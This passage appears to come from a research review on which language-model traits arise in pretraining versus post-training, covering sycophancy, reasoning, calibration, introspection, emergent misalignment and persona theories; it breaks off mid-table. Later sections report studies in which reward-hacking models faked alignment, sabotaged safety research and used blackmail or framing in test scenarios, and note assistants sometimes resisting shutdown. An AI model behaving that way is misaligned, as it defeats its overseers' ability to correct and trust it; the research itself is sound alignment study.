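Preference training can also amplify what a base model already does. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that sycophancy increases when agreeable replies are overrepresented among the base model's highest-scoring ones. If a base model accepts a false premise in 30% of its replies, and training makes each such reply four times as likely relative to the rest, the share rises to 1.2/(1.2 + 0.7), or 63%. In this example the trait comes from pretraining, but post-training adds 33 of the 63 percentage points.

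Post-training can change which questions a model yields on without much changing its average score. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 saved versions of models from 30 lineages on moral questions. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, then had the user disagree. Most lineages already yielded before post-training, and the rate typically changed only modestly between the base model and the final one, in either direction. But the base model's behaviour was a poor guide to which questions the final model would yield on. For Tülu 3 8B, the version saved after preference training removed 85% of the prediction error that remained after accounting for the model's behaviour without pressure. A different assistant made from the same base model removed 19%.

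Their base models gave in to bare objections more readily than Yao and colleagues' did. This may be because the verdicts were planted, if models are less likely to keep an answer they did not generate. At one point in its pretraining, OLMo 3 7B dropped 46% of the planted verdicts after a neutral remark.

A model can form an internal representation of sycophancy long before it behaves sycophantically. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) found directions for character traits such as sycophancy in OLMo 3 7B after 0.22% of pretraining, and these directions could still steer the finished assistant. However, a model that can represent sycophancy will not necessarily be sycophantic by default.

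Someone who had studied only assistants would probably have blamed preference training. The comparisons make it unlikely that preference training is the main cause. But they also show that after pretraining, models became much more likely to give in when a user objected without giving a reason, and to flatter people who asked for advice, which is evidence against pretraining being the only cause.

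### Reasoning

Models trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems often check their work, backtrack and try another approach. By giving base models more attempts, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) challenged the natural conclusion that the training taught these behaviors.

The study measured pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers to a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then pass@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems, and after reinforcement learning it has a 90% chance of solving each of six of them and no chance of solving the other four.

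| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 54% |
| 10 | 65% | 60% |
| 50 | 99% | 60% |

The trained model is far better on the first attempt, but the base model can solve more problems with enough attempts. The 2025 study found this pattern across several model families and in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The base models could also already produce the solutions that the trained models wrote. The study concluded that reinforcement learning had made good solutions more likely without adding new ones, so the base model limited what the trained model could solve.

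Pass@*k* can overstate a base model's abilities when answers are easy to guess. If every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 63% chance of finding the right one within 1,000 attempts. The measure also counts an ability as present if it appears once in 1,000 attempts, although a user who asks once is very unlikely to see it.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce a reasoning model's ability by steering its base model. They compared nine base models with reasoning models made from them. They used small sparse autoencoders to sort each reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 types of step, such as checking a result. For each type, they found a vector that made the base model take that kind of step when added to its activations. The base model then generated the solutions, and where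 the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add.

They scored each hybrid by how much of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model it closed, (hybrid − base)/(reasoning model − base). If the base model solved 40% of problems and the reasoning model 80%, a hybrid that solved 70% would close three-quarters of the gap. For four models trained only by reinforcement learning, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap on average, although the researchers steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens. The average was 11% for four models trained by supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, a form of distillation.

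Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, whereas distillation adds new ones. The claim about reinforcement learning needs some caution because the reasoning model still determined when to intervene, the vectors were fitted to its output, and all four reinforcement-learning models came from one project, Open-Reasoner-Zero. Using a different method, the 2025 study of pass@*k* similarly concluded that distillation can expand what a model can solve. Post-training can therefore create reasoning abilities, even if the reinforcement learning in these experiments mostly did not.

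The earlier finding that random rewards improved Qwen fits the elicitation account, since such rewards carry no information about mathematics. But a limit found in one kind of training may not hold for others. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base model can do if the training follows a curriculum.

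Some researchers have tried to distinguish elicitation from teaching by how much a model has to learn. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the performance gained by full fine-tuning. Because so few parameters cannot hold much new knowledge, the model must already have had most of the ability. *Bits That Count* measures the generalisable information that a model gains from training, and reports that a few bits from a single example can be enough to elicit an ability. Similarly, one bit is enough to tell a bilingual person which language to speak, because they already know both.

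This kind of measurement could help when a base model fails a test. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a hidden ability can look exactly like a missing one, so the model may need a lot of training or only a little. The difference matters for safety because people with little data or computing power could bring out a dangerous ability that the model already has, but teaching it a new one would take them much more work.

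## Traits that post-training removes or adds

Refusal, sycophancy and step-by-step reasoning all exist to some extent before post-training, so a researcher who studies them only in assistants may wrongly conclude that post-training created them. Other traits differ between a base model and the assistant trained from it, so a field that studied only one kind of model would generalise wrongly about some traits and miss others. Base models predict human choices slightly better than assistants do, give more varied answers, and assign probabilities that better match how often they are right. Some assistants show preferences between tasks or detect interference with their own activations, while the base models tested did neither.

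### Predicting human choices

Some researchers use language models, mostly assistants, in place of human participants. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested which models resemble people. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants and 25,906,599 responses. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions. In one experiment, participants judged whether strings of letters were English words. The participant in the published example rejected "bunkpunk", accepted "bloodshed" and mistakenly rejected "seaplane".

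To score a model, the researchers gave it the transcript up to each response and recorded the probability *p* it assigned to that response. The score is the average of −log *p*, so lower is better. A model that assigns high probability only to correct answers will do badly on "seaplane". The best model, the base version of Qwen2.5 72B, scored 1.557, the same as if it had given every actual response a probability of 21%.

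The group compared base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 3 families with their post-trained versions. The base model predicted people better in almost every pair. To express the size of the difference, they used Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (post-trained model's mean score − base model's mean score) / standard deviation of the scores.

If the base model averages 1.50, the post-trained model averages 1.55 and the standard deviation is 0.5, then *d* is 0.1. Binz and colleagues averaged *d* across experiments and found 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for models trained to reason and 0.07 for models trained to process images.

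These effects are consistent but small, since by convention even a *d* of 0.2 counts as small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.11 means that a random score from the assistant is worse than a random score from the base model about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. But the gap has grown with each generation of instruction-tuned Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Qwen's base models became better at predicting people over the same period, so worse pretraining does not explain the growing gap.

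One possible explanation is that post-training makes models overconfident in a single answer. Suppose 70% of people choose option A. A model that gives A a probability of 70% gets an average penalty of 0.61, while one that gives it 95% gets 0.93, because it is penalised heavily whenever someone chooses B. But both models rank A first, so they would be equally accurate if researchers counted only how often the top-ranked option matched the human choice. Binz and colleagues ran this test on experiments with a fixed set of options, and the post-trained models were less accurate there too, so overconfidence may contribute to the gap but can't be the only cause.

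The prompt format doesn't explain the gap either. Every model, including the instruction-tuned ones, did best without the chat format, so the group ran its main tests without it. Describing the participant's age, nationality and other characteristics in the prompt made little difference, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02.

The losses were largest in experiments on reasoning and on language processing. Binz and colleagues suggest that people reason with shortcuts that base models reproduce and that training for correct answers overwrites. They did not test this explanation directly, but results from a model called Centaur offer some support. Its developers fine-tuned a language model on human responses from Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. On tasks outside that training set, Centaur predicted people better, by an average *d* of 0.28 (standard error 0.10). Further training can therefore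 make a model more human-like when developers aim for that, so the losses in ordinary assistants probably reflect what developers reward.

A researcher who tested only assistants would underestimate how well language models can predict people. The effects are so small that this mistake would rarely reverse a conclusion, but relying on an old comparison with Qwen2 would now lead to a larger error.

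### Randomness and variety

Post-training also narrows the range of a model's answers. This helps when a question has one right answer, but hurts when many answers are equally good or an opponent is trying to guess the model's next move. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four assistants made from it: Meta's own and three from the Tülu 3 project with different amounts of post-training. They tested each at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

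The researchers first asked each model repeatedly for a random whole number from 0 to 10, until they had 1,500 usable answers. The assistants strongly favoured 7, and Meta's gave it most of the time. The base models spread their answers much more evenly, but 7 was still their most common answer. People also favour 7 when asked for a random number, so the preference probably came from human text and post-training exaggerated it. Someone who tested only the assistants could wrongly conclude that language models in general are this predictable, or that post-training created the preference for 7.

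The models then produced sequences of ten numbers. Random sequences of this kind most often contain three repeats, as did the base models' sequences, but the assistants' sequences most often contained none. Avoiding repeats is another human habit. It also evens out how often each number appears, so the larger Tülu models' counts looked more uniform than the base model's. A researcher who checked only those counts would have wrongly ranked these Tülu models as more random than the base model.

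West and Potts had the models play two games in which being predictable was a disadvantage, rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek. The opponent was a program that could see the probability of each possible move and countered the most likely one. Hide-and-seek had seven hiding places, so a perfectly random player would escape six times out of seven. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the 70-billion-parameter models.

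| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu, supervised fine-tuning only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu, all stages | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's assistant | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The base model could also be beaten, but its net result was better than any assistant's in both games. In rock-paper-scissors, the assistants were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, which the base models did not consistently show. West and Potts note that losing unpredictability might be good for safety, since mixed strategies are most useful in competitive and possibly deceptive settings.

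In the same study, people compared pairs of four-line poems written by three of the larger models. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, and an assistant wrote the most pleasant one on all four. The raters' overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (rank correlation 0.34) but not with originality (−0.08). Preference training relies on such judgments, which may be why it favours pleasant writing. The comparison was small, with five poems per model on each topic, and every model in the study descended from Llama 3.1.

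In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 post-trained models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1, to name one member of each of 95 categories, such as a tree or a tool, and to "pick a word". Each model answered every prompt eight times. The models answered "oak" 95% of the time when asked for a tree, "hammer" 95% of the time when asked for a tool, and "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked to pick a word. Asking for something unusual produced a new favourite. In an earlier version of the census with 44 models, 44% of the answers to a request for an unusual fruit were "durian" and 34% were "rambutan".

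People's answers vary more than the models' do. For 20 of the categories, Parikh had records of what American students named first when psychologists asked them to list examples. The most common answer accounted for 36% of the students' first responses on average, compared with 69% of the models' answers. Only 31% of the students named an oak first. The comparison is rough because the students were listing as many examples as they could, and all were Americans surveyed around 2004.

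Parikh tested saved versions of open models to find out when in training this agreement arises. He measured how unusual a model's answers were by their surprisal, which is the average of −log₂ of each answer's share among the 105 models' answers, with a small correction for answers that no other model gave. Each extra bit means the answers are half as common. For OLMo 3.1 32B, surprisal fell from 5.88 bits in the base model to 2.44 after supervised fine-tuning, then only to 2.15 by the end of post-training. Some of the first drop arose because the base model often failed to answer in the expected form.

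Parikh therefore also compared the probabilities that each model gave to a shortlist of about six popular answers per category. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. Supervised fine-tuning did not raise this share, but in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model it raised the existing favourites' average share of the shortlist's probability from 44% to 58%. By contrast, the base model never produced "serendipity" in 199 usable answers to "pick a word", but after supervised fine-tuning it was the most common answer, at 14%.

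Much of the agreement on "oak" among 105 models from more than twenty laboratories comes from training that the models share, rather than from a general property of language models. Assistants also differ in how much they conform. Two DeepSeek models with the same pretrained ancestor scored 1.61 and 3.23 bits, so the details of later training strongly affect conformity.

### Confidence in answers

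A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are correct. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that GPT-4's base model was highly calibrated on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and that post-training made its calibration significantly worse. But post-training also greatly improved GPT-4's results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model chooses true statements over tempting falsehoods.

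GPT-4's chart left open whether the problem lay in the assistant itself or in the chat format. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the two by testing six matched pairs on MMLU, with each assistant answering both with and without the format. They grouped answers by the model's confidence and calculated the expected calibration error,

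ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

A model whose answers all had 90% confidence but were right 70% of the time would have an error of 20 percentage points. The table shows three of the pairs and the average of all six, in percentage points.

| Model | Base | Assistant, no chat format | Assistant, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
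| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Average of six pairs | 6.2 | 19.3 | 22.0 |

Post-training caused most of the loss of calibration, and the chat format added a little. The assistants were more accurate than the base models, by 3.7 points on average when tested without the chat format, so greater knowledge does not explain the base models' better calibration. The effect varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 70B lost little calibration, while Gemma 3 4B became badly overconfident.

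The assistants' confidence in an answer also depended on who appeared to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn, then asked the assistant how likely it was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn, depending on how they asked. Presenting the assistant's answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence without retraining.

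Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the comparison to open questions, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different words. They sampled many replies to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. By this measure, base models from half a billion to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, while assistants trained with reinforcement learning were systematically miscalibrated.

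Nakkiran and colleagues also offer an explanation for why base models are well calibrated. Suppose a base model assigns 70% probability to its favoured answer on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. It could predict text better by shifting some probability to other answers on such questions. Pretraining rewards better prediction, so the model should learn this easy adjustment. But it can do so only if it can tell, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up at each answer. When it reasons step by step, the answer depends on working it has not yet produced, so the theory does not predict good calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that even base models became poorly calibrated when they reasoned this way.

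The claim that base models are well calibrated is therefore also too broad. It holds for short answers like those used in earlier tests. Researchers who had studied only assistants would have missed that good calibration can arise without anyone training for it, and might have attributed overconfidence to how language models work rather than to post-training.

### Preferences outside the assistant's turn

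Comparisons with base models also reveal traits that are new in the assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports an experiment on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its base model. The prompt is a message from a user who offers two tasks and will flip a coin to choose between them. In one version, heads means calculating the chance that two dice add up to seven, and tails means writing a program to work out how much toxic chemical in a city's water supply would do the most harm. The message breaks off just before the user reports the result.

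In a message where a coin flip decided which task it would get, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, although a fair coin should give each a probability of about 50%. The researchers repeated this with 50 prompts, pairing five tasks the model tends to prefer with five it tends to avoid, then swapping heads and tails to rule out a simple preference for the word "heads". Across these prompts, the assistant gave a substantially higher probability to the result that led to its preferred task. The base model typically gave each result about 50%.

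This is surprising because developers train the model to write the assistant's turns, and here it was completing the user's. Marks and colleagues give three possible explanations: the network as a whole may have acquired the assistant's preferences, it may have learned to predict situations that turn out as the assistant would like, or the assistant's traits may affect everything the network writes, including other people's words. The experiment cannot distinguish between them. In the published example, the unwanted task is also dangerous, so some of the effect may come from training against harmful content rather than from a general ranking of tasks.

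This evidence comes from a single matched pair, and outsiders cannot repeat the comparison because Anthropic has not released the base model. Still, the contrast with the base model makes post-training the likely source of the bias. Researchers who studied only base models would have seen about 50% and had no reason to look further. If they had studied only assistants, they could have found the bias but might have attributed it to pretraining text, in which stories tend to avoid certain outcomes.

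### Detecting injected concepts

Assistants often describe their own thoughts, but pretraining text is full of people doing the same, so these descriptions are weak evidence that a model has any access to its internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested for such access by changing those states and checking whether the model's reports changed too. To get a pattern representing a word such as "bread", he recorded a model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought.

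A response counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the injected word, and then identified the word correctly. A model that mentioned the word first could have inferred the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials under the best conditions, and never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The injections did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general push towards agreement does not explain the result.

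Lindsey also tested several base models. They often claimed to detect an injected thought when there was none, and none of them had a higher rate of correct detections than of false alarms. A base model that says "yes" half the time, regardless of whether a thought was injected, will catch many injections, but its answers can't be used to tell when one took place. Lindsey concluded that post-training is key to bringing out the ability to detect injected thoughts. He also stressed that this ability is unreliable, that the experiment puts models in an unnatural situation, and that the results do not settle whether models have experiences.

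*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the comparison with open models. The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought about as often with an injection (about 40% of trials) as without one (42%), except at the highest injection strength. At one moderate strength, the assistant version reported an injected thought in 10.8% of trials with an injection and in none without. When the researchers removed the assistant's refusal direction, its detection rate rose to 63.8%, while its false alarm rate rose only to 7.3%. They suggest that post-training teaches assistants to deny having thoughts, which hides much of their ability to detect injections. If so, post-training brought out this ability but also masked most of it, so testing the ordinary assistant would greatly underestimate it.

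The study also used the saved stages of OLMo 3.1 32B to trace when the ability appears. The model still could not tell the two kinds of trial apart after supervised fine-tuning, but it could after preference training with DPO. The researchers then ran short training experiments of their own.

| Training | Detection rate minus false alarm rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Released model after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
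| The same, plus fine-tuning on preferred replies | −13.5 |
| The same, plus DPO on preferred and rejected replies | +14.4 |
| The same, plus DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| Base model, plus DPO without supervised fine-tuning | +8.4 |

The contrast between better and worse replies mattered, since imitating the better ones alone did not help. In the Gemma assistant, the researchers found features that push the answer towards "no" by default, and earlier features that suppress this "no" when they detect an injection. They found no such circuit in the base model.

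It is less clear whether DPO created the ability or elicited it. The effect appeared after one pass through only 5,000 pairs of replies, and pairs on any of the subjects tested produced it to some extent. Training that brief and unrelated to introspection seems unlikely to have built the ability from nothing. The base model may already react to injections internally and lack only a reliable way to report them. In either case, researchers who tested only base models would have concluded that language models cannot detect injections, which is false for several assistants.

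Post-training has mixed effects on self-knowledge. It makes a model's confidence a worse guide to whether its answer is right, but it makes some models' reports about their own activations more accurate.

### Misalignment learned from reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how trainers measure success. For example, a model training on programming tasks might make its program exit before the tests can run. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic examined what else a model learns when reinforcement learning rewards such cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises their finding that models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals, although nobody had trained them to do these things. The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting,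 in which the training prompt describes the cheating as acceptable. Models trained this way still cheated, but did not become broadly misaligned.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both findings with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They took 103 programming problems, altered the tests to make them wrong, and told the model about possible ways to cheat. The models that learned to cheat did so almost every time by the end of training. To measure misalignment, the researchers used an automated auditor and two invented scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misaligned AI. In the other, it could frame a human colleague for breaking the law, which would lead the company to expand the model's role.

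Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to. Models trained with inoculation prompts scored about the same on misalignment as models that never learned to cheat. A replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts in the models it tested, so whether the prompts help may depend on the model or the training set-up.

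A base model cannot show this effect because it has not been through the reinforcement learning that produces it. The replication started from an assistant, so it did not test whether the same rewards would have a similar effect on a base model. Pretraining may still contribute. Jose and Stastny attribute the spread of bad behaviour to an existing association between reward hacking and misalignment, which the model could have learned from pretraining text, earlier post-training or both.

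They tried to break that association in advance. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, applied this view to related questions and maintained it when challenged. But after the model learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. Researchers who had examined the model only before reinforcement learning would have wrongly expected the documents to protect it.

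## The assistant as a character learned in pretraining

A model that learns to cheat can become misaligned in other ways, and one theory explains this by treating the assistant as a character. According to this theory, a language model learns during pretraining to write many characters, or personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them. The theory began with people who spent long hours using base models.

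### From *Simulators* to *the void*

*Janus' Simulators*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes three kinds of advanced AI that writers on AI safety speculated about in the 2010s. An agent pursues a built-in goal, such as stopping global warming, without further instructions. A genie carries out orders, and an oracle answers questions. GPT-3 fit none of these descriptions well. With the right prompt, it could write the words of an agent, a genie or an oracle, but it might drop that character as soon as the scene changed.

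The pseudonymous writer janus proposed another category in the essay *Simulators*, written in 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Janus called the model a simulator and the characters and situations it produces simulacra. Janus compared the model to the laws of physics, which govern everything a student does in an exam but aren't what the exam tests. Similarly, a wrong answer from GPT-3 may show only that the prompt set up a character who would get the question wrong, since a model has to imitate uninformed people as well as experts to predict human text well.

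Janus also argued that pretraining does not push a model to develop goals of its own, because it never rewards the model for the consequences of what it writes. On this view, any goals in the output belong to the simulated characters, who can have goals of any kind. Some readers doubted that "simulation" explains much about how models work, because models solve problems that could not be solved by imitating the process that produced the text alone. The argument about goals covers only training by prediction, so it does not apply to reinforcement learning, which does reward consequences.

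Three years later, *the void* (nostalgebraist, 2025) applied the idea to assistants. The essay argues that developers asked base models to play a character they had barely described, and that the models filled in the rest, partly from what people had written about language models. In replies to readers, nostalgebraist recommended that developers write a complete character with good values instead of training for a short list of virtues such as helpfulness. In nostalgebraist's view, people had described dangerous AI in great detail but had said little about what a good AI would be like.

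One reader pointed out that, when asked, assistants say they wouldn't resist being shut down, but in tests they sometimes do. The character a model has learned may therefore differ from the one its developers described. The same reader suggested training a model to be consistent with everything Abraham Lincoln wrote. If a fault then disappeared, a badly specified character would be a likely cause of that fault. Evan Hubinger agreed with almost all of nostalgebraist's essay, but doubted that discussing future misalignment has much effect on models. A group of researchers later tried to settle that disagreement by experiment.

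### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues gave the theory a name and a more exact form, while crediting janus, nostalgebraist and others with the ideas. Their persona selection model makes four claims:

1. Pretraining teaches a language model a probability distribution over personas, which includes many possible versions of the assistant, some helpful and some manipulative.
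2. Post-training updates this distribution. Each training example makes the versions that would have given that reply more probable, and the others less probable.
3. The result is still a distribution, so chance and the content of a conversation affect which version appears.
4. The persona's traits are a key influence on how the assistant behaves, so people can predict its behaviour by asking what that character would do.

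The second claim resembles Bayes' rule. If *h* is one version of the assistant, and a training example pairs the prompt *x* with the reply *y*, then

*P*(*h* | *x*, *y*) ∝ *P*(*h*) × *P*(*y* | *x*, *h*).

Suppose there are only two versions of the assistant, a careful one with a probability of 90% and a malicious one with 10%. In a training example, a user asks for a simple program and the reply contains a security hole. If the careful version would write such code 1% of the time and the malicious one 50% of the time, the probability of the malicious version rises from 10% to 85%. But if the user had asked for insecure code as an exercise, both versions might comply 90% of the time, and the probability would stay at 10%. The theory explains inoculation prompting in the same way. A bad reply is weaker evidence of a malicious character when the prompt asks for it.

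Marks and colleagues consider the strictest version of this view, in which fine-tuning only reweights what the model already predicts, somewhat too strong for the evidence. They also list five claims they do not make. They do not claim that their account explains everything an assistant does, or that post-training cannot teach new abilities. For example, no character in the pretraining text knew Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so the model must learn during post-training that the assistant knows it. They do not claim that the assistant is a single consistent character, or that the model always stays in character. After being asked to repeat one word many times, some assistants eventually produce text that resembles pretraining data. Finally, they do not claim that the simulation is always good. An assistant with advanced mathematical skills may still state that 9.11 is larger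 than 9.9.

These qualifications are reasonable, but they make the theory hard to refute. If an assistant behaves like a person, that supports the theory, and if it makes a mistake no person would make, the mistake can be attributed to the underlying model simulating the character badly. The theory is easier to test where it predicts how a particular kind of training will change behaviour, or what researchers will find inside a network.

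Some behavioural evidence suggests that the assistant is a character learned in pretraining. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". In another test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model continued by writing that the goal was making paperclips. Philosophers and writers have long used a paperclip-making machine as an example of dangerous AI, and post-training seems unlikely to have rewarded that goal. But the researchers had supplied the idea of a secret goal, so the reply is evidence about where the model gets its picture of an AI with secrets, not about whether Claude has a secret goal.

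### Why narrow training spreads

Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour affects unrelated behaviour, is some of the best evidence for the theory. In an experiment described by Marks and colleagues, Betley and others (2025) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The model began to express wishes to harm people or take over the world, though neither appeared in the code. According to the persona account, people who secretly put security holes in a user's program tend to be malicious, subversive or sarcastic, so the training made characters with those traits more probable.

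The same group found that the spread need not involve bad behaviour. A model trained to use archaic names for birds sometimes answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by stating that the United States has 38 states. Another model, trained to respond like the good Terminator of the second film, behaved like the evil one of the first when told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set. The persona account predicts the bird result, because someone who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century, but a theory about damage to safety training would not.

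Researchers at OpenAI looked for the cause of broad misalignment inside GPT-4o by using sparse autoencoders to compare the original model with versions that had become misaligned. Several features were more active in the misaligned versions. The one that most strongly controlled this behaviour, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Strengthening it made the model more misaligned, and weakening it made the model less misaligned.

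The researchers changed the feature and the model's behaviour changed with it, which is stronger evidence than a resemblance between the model's replies and a villain's. The feature's response to villains' quotations helps identify what it represents, but does not show which pretraining documents produced it or whether a model trained without such documents would have become misaligned in the same way.

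The persona account also predicts that a model can pick up a trait from a description, without any examples of the behaviour. Researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although its training had included no German replies. If descriptions of one named assistant can affect how a model responds as that assistant, descriptions of AI systems in general might affect every assistant.

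### The Assistant Axis

If the assistant is one character among many, its activations should have a recognisable position among those of other characters. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues measured this in the assistants Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026). They listed 275 roles, such as consultant, gamer, ghost and hive, and wrote five instructions for playing each. Each model answered 240 questions under each instruction, giving 1,200 replies per role. Another language model removed the replies that did not express the role.

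For each role, the researchers averaged the activations over all the words of the remaining replies. They did the same for replies that the model gave as its ordinary self. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two kinds of average:

*v* = mean activation as the ordinary assistant − mean of the averages for fully played roles.

The researchers also looked for the direction along which the roles differed most, without labelling which replies came from the ordinary assistant. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to professional ones such as evaluators and consultants. The ordinary assistant sat close to the professional end, and the direction was similar to the Assistant Axis. The order of the roles along it was also very similar across models, with correlations above 0.92.

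To find out what the axis represents before post-training, Lu and colleagues took it from the assistant versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the corresponding base models. They gave the base models openings to complete, such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". As the strength of the axis increased, the base models more often described themselves as friendly and kind and wrote about being therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals. They wrote less often about a religious or spiritual purpose. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant mainly inherits this direction from helpful human characters, and that post-training adds other associations, such as being an AI.

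The base models responded to the axis in this way without post-training, which supports the theory. But the researchers had computed the axis in an assistant model. When they analysed the base version of Gemma separately, they found nearly the same main directions, but they used replies that the assistant version had written. The base model can evidently distinguish these characters when it reads them, but this analysis doesn't show whether it would produce the same range of characters in its own writing.

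The axis also helps predict when an assistant will misbehave. In simulated conversations, the models stayed near their usual position when the topic was coding, but drifted from it when users were emotionally vulnerable or the topic was the nature of AI. In a separate test on Qwen, the further a role had moved the model from the assistant's end of the axis, the more often it answered a harmful request in the next turn (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). Distance was only part of the explanation, since playing a demon led to more harmful answers than playing an angel, though the two roles were about equally far from the assistant.

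Lu and colleagues then prevented the drift by replacing each activation *h* with

*h* − min(*h* · *v* − *τ*, 0)*v*,

where *v* is scaled to length 1 and *τ* is a minimum position on the axis. If *τ* is 5 and an activation has position 2, this moves it up to 5, while an activation at 6 stays where it is. Applied to several layers of Qwen and Llama, the method cut harmful replies to prompts that assign the model a harmful role by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. Post-training therefore seems to place a model in one region of a larger space of characters without holding it there firmly.

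### Changing the pretraining text

The evidence so far comes from models that already existed or that researchers had fine-tuned. Comparing a base model with its assistant can show that post-training changed a trait, but not which pretraining documents produced the trait. Comparing models from different developers doesn't help much, because they differ in pretraining text, design, size and post-training all at once. To show that a kind of text causes a trait, researchers have to change that text, keep everything else the same, and retrain the models. Breeders of laboratory rats made their animals genetically alike for a similar reason.

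Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. Each model learned from about 550 billion tokens, at a cost of roughly 20,000 hours of computing on an H100 chip. The four models differed in what they read about AI:

- One learned from ordinary web text.
- One learned from the same text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human beings. The filter rejected about 9% of the documents, and the researchers repeated others to make up the difference.
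- One learned from ordinary text plus artificial documents about AI systems that behave badly in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the total.
- One received the same amount of artificial text about AI systems that behave well in such situations.

The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The artificial documents described situations from 2,671 of the questions. The researchers held back the other 1,503 to check whether any effect extended to situations outside the documents. They then post-trained all four models in the same way, with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer when the prompt described it as an AI.

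| Text about AI in pretraining | Base model, covered questions | Base model, held-back questions | After post-training, covered questions | After post-training, held-back questions |
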